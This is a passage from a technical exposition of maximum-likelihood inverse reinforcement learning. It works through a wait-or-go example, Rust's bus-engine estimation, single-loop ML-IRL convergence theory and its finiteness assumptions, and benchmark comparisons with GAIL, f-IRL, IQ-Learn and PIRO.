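The algorithm reaches this value by comparing discounted counts of going. A policy that goes with probability p has an expected count of p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which is 0.976 for the demonstrator. At θ = 0, the soft-optimal policy goes with probability 0.165 and has a count of 0.664. The first gradient is 0.976 − 0.664 ≈ 0.31, so a step size of 1 moves θ from 0 to 0.31. The gradient shrinks quickly as θ rises:

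| θ | V | Probability of going | Discounted count | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0.165 | 0.664 | 0.312 |
| 5 | 5.82 | 0.441 | 0.888 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 10.43 | 0.648 | 0.948 | 0.027 |
| 15 | 15.25 | 0.782 | 0.973 | 0.003 |
| 15.87 | 16.09 | 0.800 | 0.976 | 0 |

With a step size of 1, θ takes about 140 rounds to reach 10 and about 1,400 to come within 0.1 of the answer. Near the maximum, each round removes only 0.3 per cent of the remaining error. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature of the likelihood, needs six rounds, with θ passing through 3.47, 7.66, 11.99, 14.93 and 15.81. Every round requires solving the lower-level problem in full, so a better upper-level step can save as much time as a faster solver.

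A reward of 15.87 seems high for a demonstrator who waits one time in five, but waiting sacrifices little. An agent that waits can still go at the next step, when the state will again be worth V, so it loses only a tenth of V to discounting. For it to wait 20 per cent of the time, that tenth must equal ln 5, or about 1.61, so V must be about 16.1. If γ were 0, waiting would forfeit the reward, and θ = 1.39 would explain the same behaviour. At γ = 0.99, the reward would have to be 160.7. The fitted reward therefore depends heavily on the discount factor, which the analyst chose before fitting.

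### Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm

Economists were using the same two loops more than a decade before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" became common. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied ten years of monthly maintenance records from the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, where the superintendent, Harold Zurcher, decided when to replace engines. The state is a bus's mileage since its last new engine, which Rust divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher could replace the engine at a fixed cost or keep it and pay running costs that depended on the mileage. This resembles the wait-or-go example, except that waiting makes the state worse and going restarts the process. Rust wanted to infer the costs from the decisions, and in a footnote called this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research.

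Rust's "inner" algorithm finds the fixed point of Zurcher's decision problem for given costs, and his "outer" algorithm adjusts the costs to increase the likelihood. The inner algorithm solves for EV(x, i), the expected value of next month's state after decision i at mileage x. This month's payoff plus the discounted EV(x, i) is the soft Q-value, so the inner problem is the soft Bellman equation in another notation. On his software page, *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm*, Rust describes the fixed-point calculation as a subroutine inside a standard likelihood optimiser.

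The upper levels differ only in that Rust's likelihood counts every month equally, while ML-IRL's gives the action at time t a weight of γᵗ. Without those weights, the soft values no longer cancel, and the gradient is the sum of ∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s) over the recorded decisions. In the wait-or-go example at θ = 0, each recorded "go" contributes 0.336 to this sum and each recorded "wait" contributes −0.066. The demonstrator who goes with probability 0.8 waits an average of 0.25 times per episode, so the gradient is 0.320 per episode, compared with 0.312 for the discounted likelihood. Both gradients are zero at θ = 15.87.

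Rust's gradient is exact for the recorded sample, while the difference of discounted averages is exact only for the demonstrator's true distribution. The usual way of computing Rust's gradient takes more work because it needs ∇V at every recorded state. For a model with t parameters, Oğuz and Bray count t linear fixed-point problems for the first derivatives and another t(t + 1)/2 for the second derivatives, so a full Newton step with 100 parameters would require solving 5,150 problems. The forward pass in the pseudocode handles any number of parameters at once.

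Rust solved the inner problem with the Newton–Kantorovich method rather than relying on simple sweeps. The method replaces the fixed-point equation with a linear approximation around the current guess and solves that exactly. The same linear system gives the derivatives of the values, so they take little extra computation. On an IBM PC, two iterations solved the 90-band problem in about a minute. Evaluating the likelihood and its derivatives on about 16,000 monthly observations took three more minutes, so the inner problem took only a quarter of the total time.

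The choice of inner solver later affected a published comparison. Su and Judd reported in 2012 that a rival method, which imposes the Bellman equation as a constraint, was up to a thousand times faster than Rust's. Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, pointed out that Su and Judd had solved the inner problem with simple sweeps, which took nearly 750,000 inner iterations per estimation at a discount factor of 0.995. Iskhakov and colleagues, including Rust, started with sweeps and then switched to Newton–Kantorovich steps, which reduced this to about 145. With this solver, the two methods were about equally fast on the original problem, and Rust's was faster on large samples. Its running time also hardly changed as the discount factor rose from 0.975 to 0.9999, so the factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the computation time comes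 from the simple sweeps rather than from nesting.

Each Newton–Kantorovich step solves a linear system with one equation per state, which is practical for 90 mileage bands but not for the joint angles of a robot. A neural-network reward adds more computation because, as Oğuz and Bray observe, traditional estimators would have to solve at least one Bellman equation for every update of the network's weights.

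### When the lower level is inaccurate

The gradient formula assumes that π_θ is the exact soft-optimal policy. If the solver returns some other policy π̂, the upper level moves along G(π_E) − G(π̂), which is wrong by G(π_θ) − G(π̂). The bounds of Zeng and colleagues imply that this error is at most 2L/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the two policies' occupancies, and that this distance is at most a constant times the error in the soft Q-values.

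The envelope theorem makes the *value* of a slightly wrong policy almost correct, but it does not reduce this error, because the gradient depends on the policy's occupancy, which changes in direct proportion to the mistake. A solver can thus produce a policy that scores close to the maximum on the usual measure, reward plus entropy, and still give a misleading gradient. In the wait-or-go example at the correct θ of 15.87, two sweeps starting from V = 0 produce a policy that goes with probability 0.83 instead of 0.80. Its value is 0.02 per cent below the maximum, but the gradient is −0.004 instead of zero, so the upper level moves away from the correct reward.

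If the solver makes two sweeps from zero in every round, θ settles at 13.86. It settles at 1.39 with one sweep, 15.58 with three and 15.82 with four. In each case, the solver's policy goes with probability exactly 0.8, so the fit to the data looks perfect although the reward is wrong. Stopping after K sweeps from zero is equivalent to assuming that the agent looks only K steps ahead, and the upper level finds the reward that would explain such an agent's behaviour. Someone who solved the problem accurately with the reward of 13.86 would predict that the demonstrator goes 76 per cent of the time.

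The likelihood is also flat near its maximum, which makes this worse. In this example, a constant error of 0.001 in the gradient shifts the fitted reward by about 0.34.

When V is stored as a table, the error is easy to control. If the last sweep changed V by at most δ, the remaining error in V is at most γδ/(1 − γ), which is 9δ at γ = 0.9 and 9,999δ at γ = 0.9999. A tolerance that is adequate at the lower γ may therefore be far too loose at the higher one. Iskhakov and colleagues used a tolerance of 10⁻¹³. *Model-Adaptive Approach to Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Large State Spaces* (2025) finds that the usual standard errors remain valid if the numerical error is negligible compared with the sampling uncertainty, which gives a criterion for when to stop. Because sampling uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows, the lower level must be solved more accurately for larger datasets.

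Numerical errors in the inner solution can also slow the upper level without much changing the estimates it reaches. *Fast and simple inner-loop algorithms of static / dynamic BLP estimations* (2024) examines this in models of consumer demand, which have a similar nested structure. Different inner solvers, all run to a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁴, led to mostly the same estimates but needed different numbers of upper-level evaluations. The paper's explanation is that small inner errors can make quasi-Newton methods, which infer curvature from successive gradients, choose poor step sizes even when the direction is nearly right.

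The simple bound on the remaining error no longer applies when a neural network replaces the table. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its reward updates approach a point of zero gradient on average, but it assumes that the bias in the gradient disappears as the learned Q-function approaches the optimal one. The proof does not establish whether the Q-function gets close enough in a particular training run.

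## Updating policy and reward in a single loop

Solving the lower level accurately in every round wastes computation early in a fit, because the reward is still far from its final value and the next update will change it. Zeng and colleagues designed ML-IRL to avoid this by improving the policy once and updating the reward once in each round. Each round starts from the policy that the last round produced, so the policy gets closer to optimal for the current reward as the reward changes less between rounds.

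### One round, line by line

Round k starts with reward parameters θₖ and a policy πₖ.

```
1  evaluate   Q(s,a) = soft Q-value of πₖ under the reward r(s,a;θₖ)
2  improve    πₖ₊₁(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)
3  sample     one trajectory τ_E from the demonstrations
              one trajectory τ_A from πₖ₊₁
4  compare    g = (Σ_t γ^t ∇r along τ_E) - (Σ_t γ^t ∇r along τ_A)
5  update     θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α g
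```

The Q-value in line 1 is the expected return, including entropy bonuses, from taking action a and then following πₖ. It equals the soft Q-value of earlier sections only if πₖ is soft-optimal. Lines 1 and 2 together are one step of soft policy iteration. If the reward stayed fixed, each step would give a policy at least as good as the last, and the policies would converge to the soft-optimal one.

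Lines 3 and 4 estimate the gradient G(π_E) − G(π_θ) using the improved policy πₖ₊₁ instead of the soft-optimal policy, and single trajectories instead of averages.

In the wait-or-go example with γ = 0.9, the demonstrator goes with probability 0.8. The loop starts from θ = 0 and a policy that goes half the time. Its soft value is 1.26, so Q(go) = 0 and Q(wait) = 0.9 × 1.26 ≈ 1.13, and the improved policy goes with probability 0.243. The derivative of the reward is 1 for going and 0 for waiting, so a trajectory with n waits contributes γⁿ. If the sampled demonstration is "wait, go" and the policy produces "wait, wait, wait, go", then g = 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. With a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.171, and the next round starts from this θ and the improved policy.

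When states and actions are stored in a table, line 1 of the single loop still requires a substantial calculation. For a fixed reward, evaluating the improved policy exactly is the same calculation as one Newton–Kantorovich step in Rust's inner algorithm. On a small problem, ML-IRL is therefore close to Rust's method with one inner step per reward update. ML-IRL saves more computation when neural networks represent the policy and its values, because brief training can then replace the exact evaluation.

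### Why the policy lags and how two timescales help

The update g compares the demonstrator with a policy that has not finished adapting to the current reward. In the round above, g averages 0.213 over the possible trajectories, while the exact gradient is 0.312. Here the lag only shortens the step, but it can also make the algorithm unstable. Suppose the reward for some behaviour has risen far enough to explain the demonstrations, but the policy has not yet responded. The sampled trajectory still contains too little of the behaviour, so the update raises the reward again. By the time the policy responds, the reward is too high, and the correction can overshoot in the same way.

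Zeng and colleagues prevent this by making the reward change slowly enough for the policy to keep up, a technique called two-timescale stochastic approximation. Let eₖ be the largest gap between the soft Q-values of πₖ and the soft-optimal Q-values, both under θₖ. Two facts control it. With the reward fixed, one improvement step multiplies the gap by at most γ, because it does at least as well as applying the soft Bellman equation once. Changing the reward parameters by a distance δ then moves each of the two sets of Q-values by at most Bδ. Here B is the largest possible length of ∇r, divided by 1 − γ. Together these give

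eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + 2B ‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖.

The update g has length at most 2B, so the last term is at most 4αB². Each round multiplies the old gap by at most γ and adds at most 4αB². In the long run the gap is no larger than 4αB²/(1 − γ), and halving the step size α halves this bound.

The limit is very loose. In the wait-or-go example B is 10, so the limit is 4,000α, which is useless at a step size of 1. When θ moves by the average update each time, the gap falls from 0.49 to 0.04 after one round, and by the third round the average update is within 0.001 of the exact gradient. This speed comes from the link to Newton's method, in which the error after each step near the solution is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it.

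Carrying the policy over from round to round also removes the bias of a solver that restarts from zero and stops after a few sweeps. In ML-IRL, an improvement step leaves the policy unchanged only if the policy is already soft-optimal. Once the policy stops changing, the average update can therefore be zero only at the correct reward.

Sampling noise is a second reason for small steps. At the correct θ of 15.87, the average of g is zero, but if the demonstrator goes immediately and the policy happens to wait once, g is 0.1. With a step size of 1, such differences would make θ fluctuate around the correct value with a standard deviation of about 1. A step size of 0.01 would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.1, but θ would need about a hundred times as many rounds to reach the correct value.

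### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem of Zeng and colleagues sets the step size according to the planned length of the run. For K rounds, α = α₀/K^σ, where α₀ is a positive constant and σ lies between 0 and 1. The step size stays the same throughout a run but is smaller for longer runs. They prove two results:

- The policy error in a round is the largest difference between log πₖ₊₁(a | s) and log π_θ(a | s) over all states and actions, where π_θ is soft-optimal for θₖ. Its average over the K rounds is of order 1/K + 1/K^σ.
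- The squared length of the gradient ∇L(θₖ), averaged over the rounds, is of order 1/K^σ + 1/K^(1−σ).

In the second result, the term 1/K^σ comes from the lagging policy and the curvature of the likelihood, which both matter less when steps are small. The term 1/K^(1−σ) is larger when steps are smaller. It arises because the log-likelihood cannot rise above zero, which limits the total gain in a run, and very small steps achieve that gain slowly. Setting σ = 1/2 balances the two terms, and both averages are then of order 1/√K. At this rate, halving the length of the gradient takes about 16 times as many rounds.

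The theorem therefore guarantees progress towards a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This point is the global maximum for a linear reward, but need not be for a neural-network reward. Even for a linear reward, the theorem limits only the gradient, not the distance from the best θ. In the wait-or-go example, the gradient is only 0.027 at θ = 10, even though that θ is far from the correct value.

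The proof assumes that ∇r is bounded and changes smoothly with θ. It also assumes that under every policy, the distribution over states converges at a geometric rate to a long-run distribution that does not depend on the starting state. Some constants in the proof depend on the number of states and actions, so both must be finite.

The most restrictive requirement in practice is the exact evaluation in line 1. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, points out that exact soft Q-values are usually unavailable. The version of ML-IRL that people run on robots trains the policy for a few steps instead, so the 2022 theorem does not cover it. The 2025 theorem allows approximate evaluation by very wide neural networks, but with a slower convergence rate.

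### The 2022 experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For the policy step they used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a critic network estimates soft Q-values and an actor network represents the policy. In each round, they trained both networks for ten episodes, starting from the previous weights, and then updated the reward once using five sampled trajectories rather than a single one. Following the two-timescale idea, the learning rate was 0.003 for the policy and critic and 0.0001 for the reward.

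Three of the competing methods also learn by comparing the learner's behaviour with the demonstrator's:

- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner for pairs that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. The classifier depends on the current policy and environment, so it usually makes a poor reward for new tasks.
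- AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) also trains a classifier, but builds into it a reward function of the current and next state, with the aim of reusing that reward in other environments. This works only under conditions that a later section sets out.
- f-IRL adjusts a reward that depends only on the state until the learner visits states in the same proportions as the demonstrator.

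In the main test, each method learned from a single demonstrated trajectory. The scores below are total rewards under the robot's true reward function, averaged over six random seeds. ML-IRL appears twice, once with a reward that depends on state and action and once with a reward that depends only on state.

| Robot | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL (state-action) | ML-IRL (state-only) | Demonstrator |
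|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,122 | 3,090 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,087 | 4,473 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,505 | 4,380 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,984 | 4,675 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,241 | 5,390 | 5,351 |

Zeng and colleagues left AIRL out because it performed poorly even after much tuning. They could not train IQ-Learn reliably, so its scores for Ant and Humanoid come from the paper that introduced it.

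When demonstrations are scarce, one version of ML-IRL has the highest score of any learner on every robot. Its large lead over GAIL is partly due to that scarcity. With ten demonstrations, GAIL's score on Ant rises from 1,154 to 4,234, while the state-action version of ML-IRL stays near 5,000. The lead over f-IRL is small even with fewer demonstrations, and it exceeds the reported margins of error only on Ant, where they are ±178 for ML-IRL and ±170 for f-IRL. With ten demonstrations, f-IRL scores slightly higher than both versions of ML-IRL on Hopper and Humanoid.

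Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that one form of f-IRL follows the same gradient as state-only ML-IRL, up to a constant factor. This form measures the mismatch in state visits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Both gradients are zero when the learner visits every state as often as the demonstrator, but elsewhere they can point in different directions. Suppose there are three routes, A then C, A then D, and B then D, and the learner takes each a third of the time. The demonstrator visits A on two-thirds of trips, like the learner, but visits C on half of them, compared with the learner's third. ML-IRL would leave the reward for A unchanged because the visits to A already match. f-IRL would raise it because more visits to A also bring more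 visits to C.

Zeng and colleagues also ran f-IRL and AIRL in the transfer test from Custom-Ant to Disabled-Ant, a robot with two disabled legs. They used the state-only version of ML-IRL because a reward that depends on actions can encode movements that work only for the original body. Fitting a state-only reward also doesn't require the demonstrator's actions, because the gradient depends only on the states visited.

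| Source of the reward | Reward learned on Custom-Ant | Reward learned on Disabled-Ant from Custom-Ant data |
|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL (state-only) | 187.7 | 221.5 |
| f-IRL | 156.5 | 188.9 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.4 |
| IQ-Learn | −1.0 | −11.8 |
| True reward | 320.2 | 320.2 |

ML-IRL leads in both columns, but Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error for this test, so its lead over f-IRL is less certain than its lead over IQ-Learn.

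### Later comparisons

ML-IRL still mostly outscores the methods it was compared with in 2022, but a newer method has since outscored it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the single-demonstration test on four of the robots with three seeds. ML-IRL beat behaviour cloning, GAIL and f-IRL on all four, though its lead over f-IRL on Ant (4,920 to 4,854) was well within f-IRL's margin of ±214. On Hopper it scored 3,263, below IQ-Learn's published 3,546.

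Chen and colleagues ran a broader test, comparing their own method, PIRO, with 12 existing ones on nine tasks. PIRO addresses a weakness in the reward step of ML-IRL. A gradient describes the likelihood accurately only near the current θ, so a step of fixed size can go too far and lower the likelihood. PIRO penalises each update for how much it changes the reward. Chen and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty prevents the likelihood from ever falling.

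However, the penalty in the proof is so large that it rules out any change to the reward. The proof estimates the gain from an update by holding the policy fixed. If no reward value changes by more than ε, this estimated gain is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), while the penalty is at least 2|A|ε/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. The penalty is always larger, so the best update under the theorem is to leave the reward unchanged, which satisfies the guarantee but learns nothing. PIRO itself uses a much smaller penalty and adjusts it during training, so the proof does not apply to it, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

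In the maze tasks, an ant robot has to walk to a target, and in the pen task, a robotic hand has to turn a pen. Each task came with one demonstration, except the pen task, which had ten. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | ML-IRL | Best of the 11 other existing methods | PIRO | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,383 | 3,590 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 5,573 | 1,848 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
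| Walker | 4,795 | 4,158 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 3,316 | 3,536 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| Half-Cheetah | 11,873 | 9,645 | 12,587 | 12,266 |
| Ant maze, U-shaped | 4.2 | 11.9 | 25.7 | 35.6 |
| Ant maze, medium | 0.9 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 26.9 |
| Ant maze, large | 0.3 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Pen | −251 | 44 | 254 | 1,063 |

Of the existing methods, ML-IRL performs best on every MuJoCo robot except Hopper, but PIRO beats it on all five. ML-IRL fails more clearly on the other four tasks, scoring below even behaviour cloning on each. The 2022 experiments included no task of this kind, so they did not reveal this weakness.

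Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they look. On Ant, f-IRL scored 4,572 in the 2022 test and 4,854 in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but only 980 here, although all three teams used demonstrations from the same source. The gap probably reflects differences in how each team ran the method. It is also unclear why PIRO outperformed ML-IRL. In the MuJoCo tests, PIRO made one reward step per policy update, as ML-IRL does. A single step starts from the old reward, where the penalty is zero and has no well-defined slope, so the penalty may have had little effect. PIRO's reward network also had 128 units in each hidden layer, compared with 64 in the published settings for ML-IRL.

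Another improvement changes how the learner explores but keeps the reward step the same. Soft actor-critic explores only by acting partly at random, so it can take a long time to reach unfamiliar states. In *IL-SOAR*, Viel, Viano and Cevher (2025) trained four critics on different samples of the learner's experience. Where the critics disagree, the learner has little evidence, so the method rates those actions above the critics' average to make the policy try them. With 16 demonstrations and five seeds, this improved ML-IRL on all four MuJoCo robots they tested. Across the methods they modified, it roughly halved the number of episodes needed to reach the same performance. Viel and colleagues capped the bonus for disagreement at a different level for each robot, from 0.5 to 50, so some of the gain may come from tuning. Still, the result suggests that much of ML-IRL's training time goes into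 finding good behaviour for the current reward, even with only one policy update per round.

Chen and colleagues' timings also show that a single loop does not make ML-IRL fast. One iteration took 93 to 166 seconds, depending on the task, compared with 7 to 57 seconds for IQ-Learn and 3 to 14 for GAIL. The amount of training per iteration differs between methods, so these figures do not give the total time a fit takes.

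## The assumption of finite state and action spaces

The 2022 convergence theorem for ML-IRL covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. The robots Zeng and colleagues tested the method on have infinitely many of both, because a joint angle or a motor's force can take any value within a range. Dividing each range into bins makes the problem finite, but the number of states and actions grows quickly with the number of joints and motors. A robot with six joints has 12 state dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint. With 10 bins per dimension, it has 10¹² states, and a table with one eight-byte soft value per state needs eight terabytes. If the robot has three motors with 10 settings each, the table of soft Q-values has 10¹⁵ entries.

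### Where finiteness enters

The soft value V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) contains a sum over actions. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum:

V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da,

and π(a | s) becomes a probability density. The integral can be infinite. If the reward has a lower limit and the actions range over an infinite volume, it always is, so either the actions must have limits or extreme actions must cost a great deal. The value also depends on the units. Measuring a motor's force in millinewtons instead of newtons makes the range of actions 1,000 times as long, which adds log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the entropy bonus at every step. Like a nonzero average shock in the economists' model, this leaves the policy unchanged if the process never ends, but makes an agent less willing to end an episode.

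The number of states and actions also appears in the convergence proof. Zeng and colleagues need to limit how much a policy's occupancy changes when its soft Q-values are slightly wrong. They use a result that measures the error by the Euclidean length of the whole table of errors. If each entry is wrong by e, that length is e√(|S||A|). The square root then enters their limit on the curvature of the likelihood,

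2b²C√(|S||A|)/(1 − γ)² + 2h/(1 − γ),

where b is the largest possible length of ∇r, h is the fastest rate at which ∇r can change with θ, and C is the constant from the borrowed result. It also enters the term for the policy's lag behind the reward. Liu and Zhu point out that these constants are infinite when the spaces are continuous. (They describe the factor as |S| × |A|, without the square root, but the conclusion is the same.)

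For the binned robot, the square root is about 32 million. If the step-size rule is unchanged, the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given squared gradient grows in proportion to |S||A|. Halving the bin width in all 15 dimensions multiplies that number by 32,768, although the robot is the same. The growth therefore comes from how the proof measures errors and does not show that the problem is harder.

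### The mixing assumption

The 2022 theorem also relies on mixing, the geometric convergence to a long-run distribution mentioned earlier. Zeng and colleagues assume that under every policy the process can get from any state to any other, and that its returns to a state are not restricted to multiples of some period greater than 1. In a finite space, these conditions guarantee that after t steps the distance from the long-run distribution is at most κρᵗ, for some constant κ and some ρ below 1. In an infinite space, the geometric rate must be assumed separately. A cart that starts further along an endless track, for example, may take longer to come back, and then no single κ and ρ cover every starting point.

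Tasks that end do not strictly meet the assumption. An ending is usually modeled as an absorbing state, from which the process cannot reach any other state. In the wait-or-go example, an agent that goes with probability p at each step is still waiting after t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. This probability decays geometrically, but the decay can be arbitrarily slow if p is small. An agent that always waits never reaches the absorbing state. The problem is limited in practice, because a soft-optimal agent goes with at least some minimum positive probability as long as θ stays within fixed limits.

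Discounting avoids the problem more cleanly. The occupancy of a policy is also the long-run distribution of a modified process that, after each step, restarts from a fresh starting state with probability 1 − γ. Two copies of this process that restart at the same times can behave identically after their first restart. Their distributions therefore differ by at most γᵗ after t steps, under every policy and in a space of any size, so the modified process mixes even when the original task ends.

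Liu and Zhu state the assumption in a form that is almost never true. They require the distribution at time t to approach the discounted occupancy instead of the long-run distribution. For an agent that goes with probability 0.8 at each step, with γ = 0.9, the discounted share of time before going is 12 per cent, while the long-run share is zero. Their condition can hold only if the distribution stays at its starting value under every policy. This problem affects their convergence theorem, but not the curvature bound described next, because the bound's proof does not use mixing.

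### A curvature bound that does not depend on size

For their algorithm that learns from an unfinished trajectory, Liu and Zhu differentiated the soft values twice and obtained a curvature bound that avoids the square root.

The first derivative ∇Q(s, a) is the discounted total of ∇r that the agent expects to collect after taking a in s. It changes with θ for two reasons: ∇r itself changes, and the policy shifts towards different actions. Since log π = Q − V, the shift contributes

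Σₐ π(a | s) [∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s)] ∇Q(s, a)ᵀ

at each future state. This is an average over the agent's actions, and an average does not grow with the number of things averaged. Neither ∇Q nor ∇V can be longer than b/(1 − γ), so the average is at most 2b²/(1 − γ)², whether the agent has two actions or a continuum. Adding up the discounted contributions gives

‖∇²Q‖ ≤ h/(1 − γ) + 2b²/(1 − γ)³.

The same limit holds for V, and the curvature of log π is at most twice that limit. Liu and Zhu print the last term as 2b³/(1 − γ)⁴ because of a multiplication error, but the limit still does not depend on the sizes of the state and action spaces. The limit is very loose. In the wait-or-go example at γ = 0.9, it is 2,000, while the actual curvature of the soft value at θ = 0 is 0.09.

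Liu and Zhu also prove that soft value iteration converges at the same rate as before when an integral replaces the sum over actions.

A similar argument bounds the term for the policy's lag without depending on the size of the space. If every soft Q-value is wrong by at most e, the choice probabilities in each state are wrong by at most e/2 in total variation. Suppose one agent follows the exact policy and another follows the approximate one, with their random choices matched to agree as often as possible. While they are in the same state, they choose different actions with probability at most e/2 per step, so their occupancies differ by at most e/(2(1 − γ)). This argument requires neither a finite space nor the mixing assumption.

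The remaining problem is computational. Liu and Zhu's algorithm, like the 2022 one, requires exact soft Q-values, which a program can usually only approximate in a continuous space.

### Very wide neural networks

Zhang and colleagues analyse a version of ML-IRL in which neural networks approximate both the reward and the soft Q-values. States may be continuous, but the actions must still be finite. In each round, the algorithm draws one transition (s, a, s′) and computes how far the Q-network is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation:

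δ = Q(s, a) − r(s, a; θ) − γ log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b).

It adjusts the network slightly to reduce this mismatch, updates the policy using an average of the weights so far, and updates the reward by one step.

Each network has one hidden layer of m units. Its output is the average of the units' activations, each multiplied by a fixed random sign, and training changes only the weights going into the units. After every step, if the Q-network's weights are further than R from their random starting values, the algorithm moves them back to within that distance.

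"Overparameterised" here means that m is very large. With many units, each unit's weights need to change only a little, so few units switch on or off during training. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights. A reward that is linear in the weights makes the likelihood concave, and Zhang and colleagues use an approximate version of this fact to argue that a stationary point is close to a global maximum.

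They prove that after K rounds the average policy error is at most of order

K^(−1/8) + R^(3/2) m^(−1/2) + R^(5/4) m^(−1/4),

with a similar result for the squared gradient. Reducing the first term to ε takes of order ε⁻⁸ rounds, so halving ε takes 256 times as many. Under the 2022 theorem, with exact soft Q-values, the order is ε⁻². Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 would take 100 rounds with exact values and 100 million with networks. A nested version of the algorithm, which makes k + 2 Q-network updates in round k, needs only ε⁻⁴ reward updates. Its Q-network updates still add up to order ε⁻⁸, so in these bounds the single loop saves no work on the Q-network.

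More training does not reduce the terms that contain m. The slowest to shrink falls as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many units. Zhang and colleagues list the need for very wide networks as a limitation.

The definition of the network creates a more serious difficulty. Because the output is an average over m units, moving the weights by a distance R can change it by at most R/√m. With a million units and R = 10, the Q-network's output can change by only 0.01, and its random starting value is also close to zero. The wait-or-go example at θ = 1 and γ = 0.9 already requires two Q-values that differ by 1.26. A larger R would allow this, but the error terms vanish only if R grows more slowly than m^(1/5), in which case R/√m shrinks to zero. So in the limit where the guarantee becomes exact, the network can represent only Q-functions that are zero everywhere.

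The accompanying result on sample size has the same problem. The number of demonstrations required is proportional to 1/m², so for 1,000 units, γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, it is only 0.07 of a trajectory. Dividing by √m instead of m, a common choice in the theory of wide networks, would allow the output to change by up to R at any width, but the error terms would have to be derived again.

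The theorem also needs stronger conditions on the data than the 2022 theorem. One condition rules out distributions that concentrate on particular inputs. An absorbing state that the process reaches with positive probability violates this condition whenever the inputs have more dimensions than there are actions, so this theorem, too, excludes many tasks that end.

### What people run on robots

| | States | Actions | Soft Q-values | Rounds for a squared gradient of ε |
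|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, theorem | finite | finite | exact | ε⁻² |
| Liu and Zhu, theorem | continuous | continuous | exact | ε⁻², up to logarithms |
| Zhang and colleagues, theorem | continuous | finite | wide network | ε⁻⁸, plus an error from width |
| Soft actor-critic in the experiments | continuous | continuous | small network | no guarantee |

Both robot studies, by Zeng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, used soft actor-critic with two hidden layers of 64 units. Zhang and colleagues justify using it in place of the soft Q-learning they analyse on the grounds that the two are closely related. However, their networks were far from the widths in their theorem, and the robots' actions were continuous.

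Soft actor-critic avoids the integral over actions by sampling actions from the actor network and averaging Q(s, a) − log π(a | s). This average equals the soft value only if the actor's distribution is exactly proportional to exp Q. Otherwise it is too low by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The actor usually produces a single bell-shaped distribution. If a robot has two equally good and clearly different ways to move, an actor that covers only one of them underestimates the value by about log 2, or 0.69. If the demonstrator uses both, the reward update will raise the reward for the movement the actor neglects, even if the reward was already correct. None of the three theorems covers this error. The case for using the method on robots rests on the scores in the previous section, which show that the learned policies perform well but are weak evidence of how accurate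 the rewards are.

### Infinite values without discounting

A finite space does not guarantee finite soft values unless the discount factor is below 1. In the wait-or-go example with γ = 1 and free waiting, the soft Bellman equation is

exp V = exp θ + exp V,

which no finite V satisfies. The agent can collect entropy for as long as it likes and still earn θ at the end.

A program may not detect the failure. Starting from V = 0, k sweeps give V = log(1 + k exp θ). At θ = 1, this is 7.9 after 1,000 sweeps and 14.8 after a million. The change per sweep is about 1/k, so a program with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ stops after roughly a million sweeps and returns 14.8. Under the corresponding policy, the probability of going is about one in a million.

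If each wait costs w, the equation has the solution V = θ − log(1 − exp(−w)), which is finite for any positive w. The agent then goes with probability 1 − exp(−w), whatever θ is, because it will eventually collect θ and, without discounting, delay does not reduce its value. No number of recordings would therefore reveal θ. With two ways to wait, however, the value is finite only if w exceeds log 2, because the number of possible waiting sequences doubles at each step.

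### Two hundred million road segments

Route planning raises this problem on a large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) fits rewards to recorded trips on a road graph with 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto another segment. The destination is absorbing, there is no discounting, and no segment has a positive reward. That last condition alone does not keep the values finite, as free waiting shows. The penalty for driving must also outweigh the growing number of possible detours.

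With certain outcomes and no discounting, the soft Bellman equation becomes linear in z(s) = exp V(s):

z(s) = Σ_s′ exp r(s, s′) z(s′).

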